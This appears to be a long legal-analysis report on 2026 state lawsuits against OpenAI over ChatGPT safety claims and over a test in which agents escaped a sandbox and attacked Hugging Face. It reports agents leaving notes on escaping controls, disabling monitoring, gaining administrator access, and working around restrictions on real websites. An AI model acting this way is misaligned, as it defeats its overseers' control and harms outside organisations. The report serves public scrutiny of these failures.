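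Much of the complaint's section on Altman is about his character. Florida says that employees at Loopt, his first company, twice tried to remove him, and that partners at Y Combinator, the investment firm he later led, accused him of putting his own projects first. Of the section's 32 footnotes, 21 cite one New Yorker article. Courts generally do not let a plaintiff use evidence that someone lied on other occasions to prove that he lied on this one, so a jury may never hear some of this material.

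Two episodes are more relevant because they concern safety reviews at OpenAI. In December 2022, Altman allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, and the board then learned that the panel had not approved all of them. In 2023, he allegedly told OpenAI's president that a model did not need a safety review, citing advice from the company's lawyers. The general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". If Florida obtains that message, it will not have to rely on a magazine's account of it.

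Florida can also draw on sworn testimony from the trial in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, described a "toxic culture of lying", while Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". But the consumer-protection counts are about customers, and a chief executive can mislead a board without misleading customers.

### What a penalty could amount to

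Florida asks for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, plus damages, restitution and its legal costs. It does not propose how to count violations. It alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, tens of thousands of them under 13. The maximum penalty would be $200 million if a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children under 13, and $20 billion if it counted one for each of two million users. As in the New Mexico cases against Meta, the penalty could depend more on what the court counts as a violation than on the number of false statements.

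### To federal court and back

OpenAI moved the case to a federal court in Fort Pierce. In July, Florida asked the judge to send it back to state court, calling OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accusing the company of trying to delay the case, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026).

Defendants can often move a lawsuit to federal court simply because they and the plaintiff are from different states. But a state government does not count as a citizen of any state for this purpose, so OpenAI probably needed to show that the case depended on federal law. Count IV was the obvious basis for that argument because it rests on alleged violations of COPPA, a federal law.

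To keep the case in state court, Florida wrote in its complaint that it was bringing no federal claim and disavowed any that a reader might find there. It cited COPPA only as a standard for deciding what is unfair under Florida's statute. A federal court can still hear a state-law claim that depends on a disputed and important question of federal law, but that exception is narrow.

In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that the ruling rested on the state's consumer-protection claims. Federal law generally bars appeals against such orders. The judge decided only which court should hear Florida's claims, not whether they are sound. The ruling gives other states a model for using federal privacy law without ending up in federal court.

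### The request to stop new models

On 28 September, two weeks after news of that ruling, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the case is decided. The state wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), it also wants the company to stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and accuracy, collecting young children's data without parental consent, using first-person language and prolonging conversations. The order would also bind Altman, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

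Florida argued that OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for restraint, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). This works better as rhetoric than as a legal argument, because an executive can consistently support a rule that slows every developer and oppose an order that slows only one.

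A court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. Florida's requests about advertising and children's data follow closely from its June complaint, and OpenAI could comply with them while the case continues.

The ban on developing new models goes much further. Florida supports it with incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, an attack on the software service RubyGems and access to an Australian Medicare portal. None of these appears in the June complaint, which is about a chatbot. The closest it comes is an objection to designing and offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing". A county judge would also have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail and who is qualified to provide one. OpenAI could cite the four outside organisations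 it said in November were examining its models on site, and the judge would have to assess whether their access was good enough.

Keeping minors off ChatGPT is easier to define but difficult to do, because OpenAI would have to check the age of every user in Florida, including adults. The order would also exclude teenagers whose parents had agreed to let them use ChatGPT, although Florida objected in its June complaint to the lack of parental consent. Requiring age checks and parental consent would fit the complaint more closely. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026.

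### Eight suits on one day

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court in their own state. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the filings, used the same counsel and included long identical passages.

Like Florida, the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe and trustworthy when it was harmful. They say it encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of maintaining a façade of safety, partly by pledging computing power for safety research. Bernard and Hendrix call the pledge "unfulfilled", though OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet it.

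The states also claim that OpenAI's age classifications of 12+ and 13+ for its app were misleading, which may help their case more than the pledge does. The ratings reach consumers directly, because parents can see them when deciding whether to let a child download the app. They can also be checked, because app stores generally base ratings on what developers tell them about an app's content. If OpenAI's answers understated the sexual or violent material that ChatGPT could produce, the states would have a specific false statement on record.

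Iowa's suit adds a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Its attorney general, Brenna Bird, had led 15 states in demanding answers about the Hugging Face attack in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The count extends the litigation from a product people use to experiments inside the company. Iowa will have to connect those experiments to harm or risk in Iowa, which will be difficult because the known victim was another technology company.

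Montana adds claims under state privacy law over data collection, a recurring concern in the suits involving minors. These claims do not require anyone to have seen an advertisement. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. If conversation records support this allegation, Arizona could argue that ChatGPT undermined the parental supervision that OpenAI relies on as a safeguard.

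The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Researchers have not agreed on a way to show this, so such an order could amount to an indefinite ban.

Filing separately has advantages for the states. Federal judges can combine related cases from around the country, but state judges have no equivalent procedure for cases in different states. OpenAI therefore has to defend itself in each state, and a defeat for Kansas would not end Nebraska's case. The disadvantage is that judges may reach conflicting decisions about the same sentence on a website.

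### Texas and other governments

Texas sued on 23 October, becoming the ninth state to do so after Florida. California followed in November with a case about the Hugging Face attack. The Canadian province of British Columbia had sued in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report credited to the newsletter Platformer.

Other states have investigated without suing. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) lists Pennsylvania among the states suing OpenAI, but it links to the state's complaint against Character.AI.

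The same blog counted around 80 injury and state cases against OpenAI in mid-October and argued that lawyers would have to consider how a bankruptcy might unfold. That is speculative, since most of the cases are at an early stage. The possibility still matters to the states because Character.AI's bankruptcy has left them competing with other creditors.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded to the eight suits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks, and ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards that it introduced in August 2026. According to Levy, the company also said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour.

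These measures could help OpenAI resist an injunction, because a court has less reason to order a change that the company has already made. They are less useful for defending its earlier statements. ChatGPT for Teens arrived two months after Florida sued, so it cannot show that OpenAI's claims about teenagers were accurate before then. A rule requiring parental permission also gives teenagers little protection if nobody checks their age or asks the parent.

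OpenAI added that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. The first figure is good evidence of the benefits that a court must weigh in an unfairness claim. The second is less reassuring because a low average is compatible with some teenagers using ChatGPT heavily. If 95 of 100 teenagers used it for five minutes a day and the other five used it for three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. The states' worst examples involve people in long, intense conversations, so the number of heavy users would be more informative.

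OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". According to the states, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, which is a sensible reason to start with OpenAI, although a judgment against it would not bind its rivals. Meta's $18 billion settlement in August also began with one company, which agreed to stronger protections for children and quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

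### Elected officials and private lawyers

Attorneys general can gain from these cases before a judge rules. Florida and six of the eight states that sued on 14 October were due to elect an attorney general on 3 November. Filing a suit brings immediate publicity, while a defeat in court may come years later. That gives officials a reason to ask for dramatic orders they are unlikely to win. Florida's request to halt new models, which Uthmeier promoted in a video on X, may be an example.

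Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. By contrast, 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. But Arizona's Kris Mayes and California's Rob Bonta are Democrats, so partisanship only partly explains the suits.

Private lawyers' interests may differ from the state's. Florida's complaint lists three lawyers from the firm Keller Postman alongside the state's own staff. It asks for attorneys' fees but does not disclose how the firm will be paid. A firm that receives a share of the money has reason to prefer a large payment to a smaller one with strict safety terms. States that share counsel can also repeat the same mistakes, because an error in a common passage appears in every complaint that uses it.

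States have practical reasons for hiring such firms. A small consumer-protection office would struggle to review millions of internal messages while fighting a company of OpenAI's size, and states that share counsel can avoid paying several times for the same research. An official's ambition also does not make an allegation false. OpenAI can ask each court to dismiss weak claims, and a judge must approve any injunction. The risk is greater in a settlement, where the two sides choose the terms and most of the evidence may stay private. Publishing the fee agreements would let voters see whether the lawyers stood to gain from accepting money in place of safety measures.

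### Harms that no promise covered

The suits also combine claims of broken promises with injuries that have little to do with a promise. The people killed at Florida State University were not relying on an OpenAI advertisement. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and Florida does not say whether OpenAI had by then published its post about keeping teenagers safe. These deaths could lead a jury to punish OpenAI for a vague mission statement that the jury would otherwise dismiss as puffery.

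Florida has a good legal answer, because most of its counts do not require OpenAI to have made a promise. The negligence count, for example, depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Evidence of injury can also be relevant to a deception claim. If ChatGPT regularly helps teenagers plan self-harm, that is a reason to think the statement "helps keep teens safe by default" was misleading.

But Florida has not separated its claims clearly enough. Each of its ten counts incorporates all 171 paragraphs of factual allegations, from the tamale advertisement to the shootings, so OpenAI has to work out which events support which claim. The judge could require Florida to match each allegedly false statement with its date, its audience and the evidence that it was false. That would also matter for penalties, because a death that supports a negligence claim does not add to the number of deceptive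 statements.

It also helps to bring both kinds of claim, because companies then gain less by staying silent about safety. A company that said nothing would avoid the fraud count, but it could still face the other nine, because the deception count also covers failing to warn of dangers. Companies have more to gain from silence under California's SB 53, where a vague promise is harder to break than a specific one.

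## California and OpenAI: the 2025 restructuring agreement and the 2026 lawsuit

OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity is probably too vague to support a deception claim on its own. But it has legal force because OpenAI's founders made it the purpose of a charity, which they incorporated in Delaware in 2015. Unlike the owners of an ordinary business, who can change its mission whenever they like, a charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court if they don't.

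California and Delaware used this power in October 2025 to set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. A year later, California sued OpenAI after OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, but the case was mainly about consumer protection.

### Why two states supervise OpenAI

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or loosely defined to sue for themselves, so state law gives the attorney general the job of suing on their behalf. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of charities from elsewhere. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so both attorneys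 general oversee it.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for changes, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests.

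In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) called the mission its "North Star" and said it had changed its structure to pursue that mission against competitors "focused on private gain". This argument has some merit, because a charity funded by donations could hardly pay for the computing power that advanced models need. But it would also justify almost any structure that raised more money.

The petitioners OpenAI was answering wanted Bonta to go much further. In a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, they asked him to have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits, which would pursue the purposes they said OpenAI had "forsaken". These nonprofits would have had no commercial reason to favour OpenAI, but they might have had a great deal of money and no power to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

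### The terms of October 2025

Bonta chose to keep the nonprofit in charge of the company. OpenAI made its commitments to him in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding*, dated 27 October 2025, and made similar ones to Delaware. In return, neither attorney general objected to the restructuring.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed with California | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
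| Control | The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | This lasts only while the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The agreement does not define a safety or security issue |
| Safety and Security Committee | It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if a model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds | The committee decides whether to act |
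| Notice | Bonta gets 21 days' warning before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its shares or a headquarters outside California | He has no express veto |
| Information | Senior company staff meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company reports publicly each year on its mission | The agreement does not list what OpenAI must disclose |

The rule on safety decisions departs furthest from ordinary company law. Suppose that delaying a model by three months for more tests would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales. The directors may not consider the shareholders' loss when they decide whether safety requires the delay. But they could still argue that OpenAI needs the money for its mission, much as the company argued when it defended the restructuring. An outsider would struggle to tell that reasoning from an ordinary interest in profit.

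The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. OpenAI must notify Bonta before it materially changes the committee's authority, so the committee is harder to weaken quietly than a safety framework.

The two boards are less separate than this suggests. OpenAI had to ensure within a year that one director besides Kolter served only on the nonprofit's board. The others may sit on both boards, and so supervise a company they also help to run. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but his return within days supports Weissman's view that the nonprofit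 lacked real control.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time. The stake gives the foundation a lot of money to spend on charity, but also a financial reason to want the company to grow. That makes the rule that directors must ignore money on safety questions more important. CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI how it would keep the foundation independent and got no answer.

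Bonta's interests were mixed too. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California among his achievements, alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. The agreement also includes praise for the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state. These help Californians, but they do little for a charity meant to benefit all of humanity.

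Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the deal, counted 20 concessions across the two states' agreements in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It still considered the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the first proposal, mainly because of the rule on safety decisions. In a spring 2026 statement from the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle of Economic Security California urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Her group also wanted him to assess whether the foundation was honouring its commitments and could oversee the company independently.

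### Elon Musk's case over the same promise

Olle's statement referred to new evidence from a "high-profile lawsuit". Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and early donors, had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding promise. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and produced the sworn testimony about Altman that Florida can now use. It did not undo the restructuring, and California sued the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, that November.

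Musk's motives were easy to attack because he also owned xAI, one of OpenAI's competitors. Weeks before the trial, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk, who he said had tried to "wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)). An attorney general doesn't run a competing AI company and can act without having given OpenAI any money, so public supervision of a charity is more than a substitute for suits by its donors.

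### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The test was supposed to run in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The models got out, apparently concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company.

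According to California's complaint, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). They took roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

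Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. In a longer report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports two seemingly conflicting statements about the damage. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily have concluded that no company's customers were affected.

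### The letter from 15 states

On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman about the attack, arguing that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They did not identify a particular statute or misleading statement. They demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and of any staff requests for better safeguards. The demand to preserve evidence was the most useful, because a company that destroys relevant records after such a warning risks court sanctions.

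The attorneys general had no inside information and relied on press coverage. According to that coverage, an agent had left notes explaining how future agents could free themselves from OpenAI's controls, and monitoring systems had become disconnected in earlier tests. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the amount of data its tests produced. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI had warnings about its agents and its ability to monitor them.

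The states also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' ability to carry out complex attacks until it could show that it could run the tests safely. But OpenAI had promised the White House this kind of testing in 2023, and a developer that stops testing while it keeps building stronger models will know less about what it is releasing. It would be better to test in a properly isolated environment, which the letter would have allowed.

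Eight of the 15 signers have sued OpenAI, mainly over ChatGPT. California did not sign, and ran its own investigation.

### The investigation and the subpoena

Bonta announced his investigation in September. On 25 September, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models. On 30 September, Bonta served an investigative subpoena and was also monitoring other AI companies' compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI's pause ended on 1 October.

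Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those messages contained only high-level descriptions of some incidents. If this is accurate, California still lacked the internal records that would best show what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack.

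OpenAI disputes Bonta's account of its cooperation, saying it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to do so. Seven weeks is a short time to collect and review technical logs from dozens of incidents, and companies often negotiate over the scope of a subpoena. But a complete list of the incidents should have been quicker to produce, because OpenAI had already told the office that there were more than 80.

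### The promises California calls deceptive

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. California makes its allegations "on information and belief", as Florida mostly did. Its complaint focuses on what OpenAI told people about its experiments, rather than on how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT, which is Florida's focus.

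| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges happened |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to contain its models | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment |
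| It applied safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed safeguards when training and testing models |
| Its Preparedness Framework called for continuous, robust monitoring | It failed to put such monitoring in place |

The claim about constant oversight is the easiest to check. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. A company that was constantly watching its agents should have noticed hundreds of them attacking someone else's servers for two and a half days. OpenAI could reply that it recorded the agents' activity throughout but failed to recognise what it meant. But most people would expect "oversight" to include noticing an attack as well as recording it.

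The third claim is harder for California because removing a filter to measure a model's abilities is not necessarily unsafe, as long as the sandbox works. Whether OpenAI misled anyone depends on whether a reasonable reader would have taken "safeguards" to mean filters on every experimental model or protection suited to each stage of development.

It also matters whether OpenAI ignored the warning signs or missed them. If staff saw that agents had escaped and OpenAI kept promising secure tests, its statements look knowingly false. If nobody noticed, OpenAI may have believed what it said, but it had little basis for boasting about its monitoring. California has not yet said which it believes happened, and the records it has subpoenaed could settle the question.

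OpenAI's later disclosures help the state's case. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites this episode, along with OpenAI's own research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The episode is a good reason to doubt that the improvements OpenAI promised in August had solved the problem, though it cannot by itself show that an earlier public statement was false when OpenAI made it.

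### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California brings its first claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so California does not have to prove personal reliance, as Florida must for its fraud count. The ban on unfair practices can also cover the reckless testing itself.

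The claim still doesn't fit the facts well, because Hugging Face was not a ChatGPT customer misled by an advertisement, and few consumers know how OpenAI isolates its experiments. The state's best argument may be that OpenAI misled businesses that give its agents access to their own systems. These businesses have good reason to care whether OpenAI can control its agents, and might have chosen another supplier if they had known about dozens of failures.

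California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged practices. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, or $400,000 in all. If it counted each Californian whom OpenAI's statements had misled, the maximum could reach billions of dollars. Profits would be hard to calculate because an internal test earns nothing directly. The state would have to show how much OpenAI had gained by developing models faster or more cheaply than it could have with proper controls.

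A public nuisance claim fits the facts better in one respect, because it protects people who had no dealings with OpenAI. California alleges that rogue agents could interfere with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions", according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Nobody has accused OpenAI's agents of shutting down a hospital or a power grid, and the state's argument is mostly about what could happen in the future.

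Risk alone is sometimes enough to establish a nuisance. For example, a court can act against a company that stores explosives beside a school before anything explodes. The question is whether OpenAI's tests are comparably dangerous. California points to attacks on databases of widely used computer code, public information websites and a foreign government's health records, and to an incident in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. These examples make the risk more concrete, but OpenAI can argue that most failures did little damage and that it has since strengthened its controls.

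The state also wants a court order to end the nuisance and the alleged unlawful practices. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to isolate dangerous tests properly and have staff respond to alarms within a fixed time. Such an order would address the failure that led to the attack and would be much easier to enforce than Florida's proposed ban on developing new models.

### More than 80 incidents and 27 disclosures

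According to California's complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The significance of the gap depends on what counts as losing control. OpenAI prefers the term "misalignment" and says it has built a framework to identify when an agent's actions do not match the company's instructions or goals. That category could include an agent that cheats on a coding task without leaving its sandbox, whereas "loss of control" suggests something more serious. The count of 80 overstates the danger if OpenAI gave investigators a list of every misaligned action and California called them all losses of control. The state's description is fair if OpenAI itself used the phrase, or if all 80 cases involved agents getting past a barrier.

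Delay may also explain part of the gap. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. If the two totals count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed another eight in the following month. A company may have good reasons to wait, such as giving a victim time to fix a weakness before it becomes public, but that would not justify keeping an incident secret indefinitely, especially from the victim.

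OpenAI had no general duty to publish every incident, and SB 53's confidential reports cover only a few serious kinds of incident. The omitted incidents would support a deception claim if OpenAI had presented its 27 disclosures as a complete list or used them to suggest that failures were rare. If it had said clearly that it was publishing selected examples, the omissions would be much weaker evidence of deception, though still important to the public.

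A table of all the incidents could settle most of the dispute if it showed when each one happened, when OpenAI discovered it, whether it affected anyone outside the company and when OpenAI told them. Even five undisclosed attacks on other organisations would be worse than fifty-three failures contained within OpenAI's own systems, which would be worrying but would not necessarily have put the public at risk.

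### OpenAI's reply and Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the company's technical reports, its stronger safeguards and its work with independent investigators.

Anthropic's experience partly supports him. In April a researcher asked an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did both, and also found a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but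 suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

One of these cases shows that Anthropic's monitoring was also inadequate. In July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police marked the tip as spam but later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack within days, but only because the victim told it.

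The two companies' incidents still differ greatly in severity. A false tip can waste an investigator's time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, but hundreds of agents breaking into a company's servers is far more serious. Anthropic also responded more cautiously in at least one respect, because it cut off live internet access for a whole class of tests. OpenAI promised tighter restrictions on internet access, which may be enough if they work.

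By late July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, according to KQED. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI may have had better controls, less capable agents or undisclosed incidents. If attorneys general pursue only the companies that disclose failures, the others have a reason not to disclose theirs. Bonta could reduce that incentive by asking every major developer for the same records and treating prompt, complete disclosure as a reason for leniency.

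OpenAI's promises about its own tests could be misleading even if every lab has the problem. The claim that every lab had identified the problem also makes it easier to argue that the attack was foreseeable. California alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If OpenAI knew its agents might escape, it had more reason to watch them closely and less excuse for assuring the public that they could not escape.

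### The laws California did not put first

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53 or the 2025 agreement. California could still invoke SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices, but it did not present the suit as its first attempt to enforce SB 53.

That choice makes some of the case harder to prove. The allegation about missing monitoring fits SB 53's duty to follow a framework, which does not depend on anyone being misled. However, OpenAI has named a document other than the Preparedness Framework as its framework under that law. Bonta can avoid that dispute by treating the monitoring promise as a deceptive public statement, but he then has to show that the promise was likely to mislead people.

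The 2025 agreement offered California another way to bring a claim against OpenAI. It sends disputes to the same San Francisco court where Bonta filed this suit, and it preserves both sides' rights in other litigation. California alleges that OpenAI had a culture of putting growth ahead of safety. If the company's directors approved risky tests for financial reasons, they may have broken the rule that they consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. The state would not need to show that a consumer had read any of OpenAI's statements. It would need evidence of what the directors knew and why they acted, and evidence of a general culture of haste would not be enough.

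A claim under the agreement would also draw attention to the Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could arguably have required a safer sandbox or stopped the test. It would be useful to know whether anyone told the committee that OpenAI was testing models without their usual filters, or that agents had already escaped. If nobody did, the committee's power to halt a release gave the public little protection from a model that caused harm before release.

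The agreement might also have helped Bonta get information. OpenAI must make senior staff available to his office at least every quarter and provide timely information about its operations. This is narrower than a subpoena, and OpenAI could argue that it does not cover detailed incident records. But any reassurances about testing that the company gave in those meetings while its agents were escaping could matter more than statements in a blog post.

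Bonta may still add such claims if the evidence supports them. His suit names the OpenAI Foundation as one of the defendants, even though he is responsible for protecting its charitable assets. Any penalty the foundation paid would come out of those assets. An order to make the tests safer would serve the charity's purpose more directly than a penalty would.

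## The companies' legal defences and how courts have received them

No state suing OpenAI has yet obtained a ruling on whether the company broke the law. Private lawsuits over chatbots and older ones over social media are the best guide to how courts may receive OpenAI's defences.

What a ruling means depends on the stage of the case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. At summary judgment, the judge looks at the evidence and decides whether there is anything for a jury to resolve. A company that loses either motion has to keep defending the case, but nobody has found it at fault.

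| Case | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, over a false accusation by ChatGPT | Summary judgment, May 2025 | OpenAI won |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, over a teenager's suicide | Motion to dismiss, May 2025 | Most claims went ahead; the parties later settled |
| K.G.M.'s suit against Meta and other social-media companies | Summary judgment, November 2025 | Sent to a jury |
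| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, California | Coordination order, February 2026 | Twelve suits grouped in one court |
| Suits over shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | Motions to dismiss, 2026 | OpenAI has filed its arguments |

### Free speech

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbots. The company argued that courts had repeatedly used the First Amendment to dismiss suits blaming speech for a death, including a minor's suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes a second argument, that a ruling for Garcia would violate users' right to receive speech.

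This defence has precedents. In 1988 two people ate mushrooms that a published guide had identified as safe, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, starts from that case to make the argument for protecting chatbots. But a chatbot, unlike a guidebook that is the same for every reader, composes its answer for one person, who may already have told it that they are 14 or suicidal.

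In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that Character Technologies could assert its users' free-speech rights, much as the US Supreme Court once let a beer seller argue on behalf of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video-game characters without explaining how the two were alike. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person who hands a decision to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice.

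The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that also published Tone's article, calls this analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE had urged an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The case settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener’s First Amendment*, so no higher court reviewed the order.

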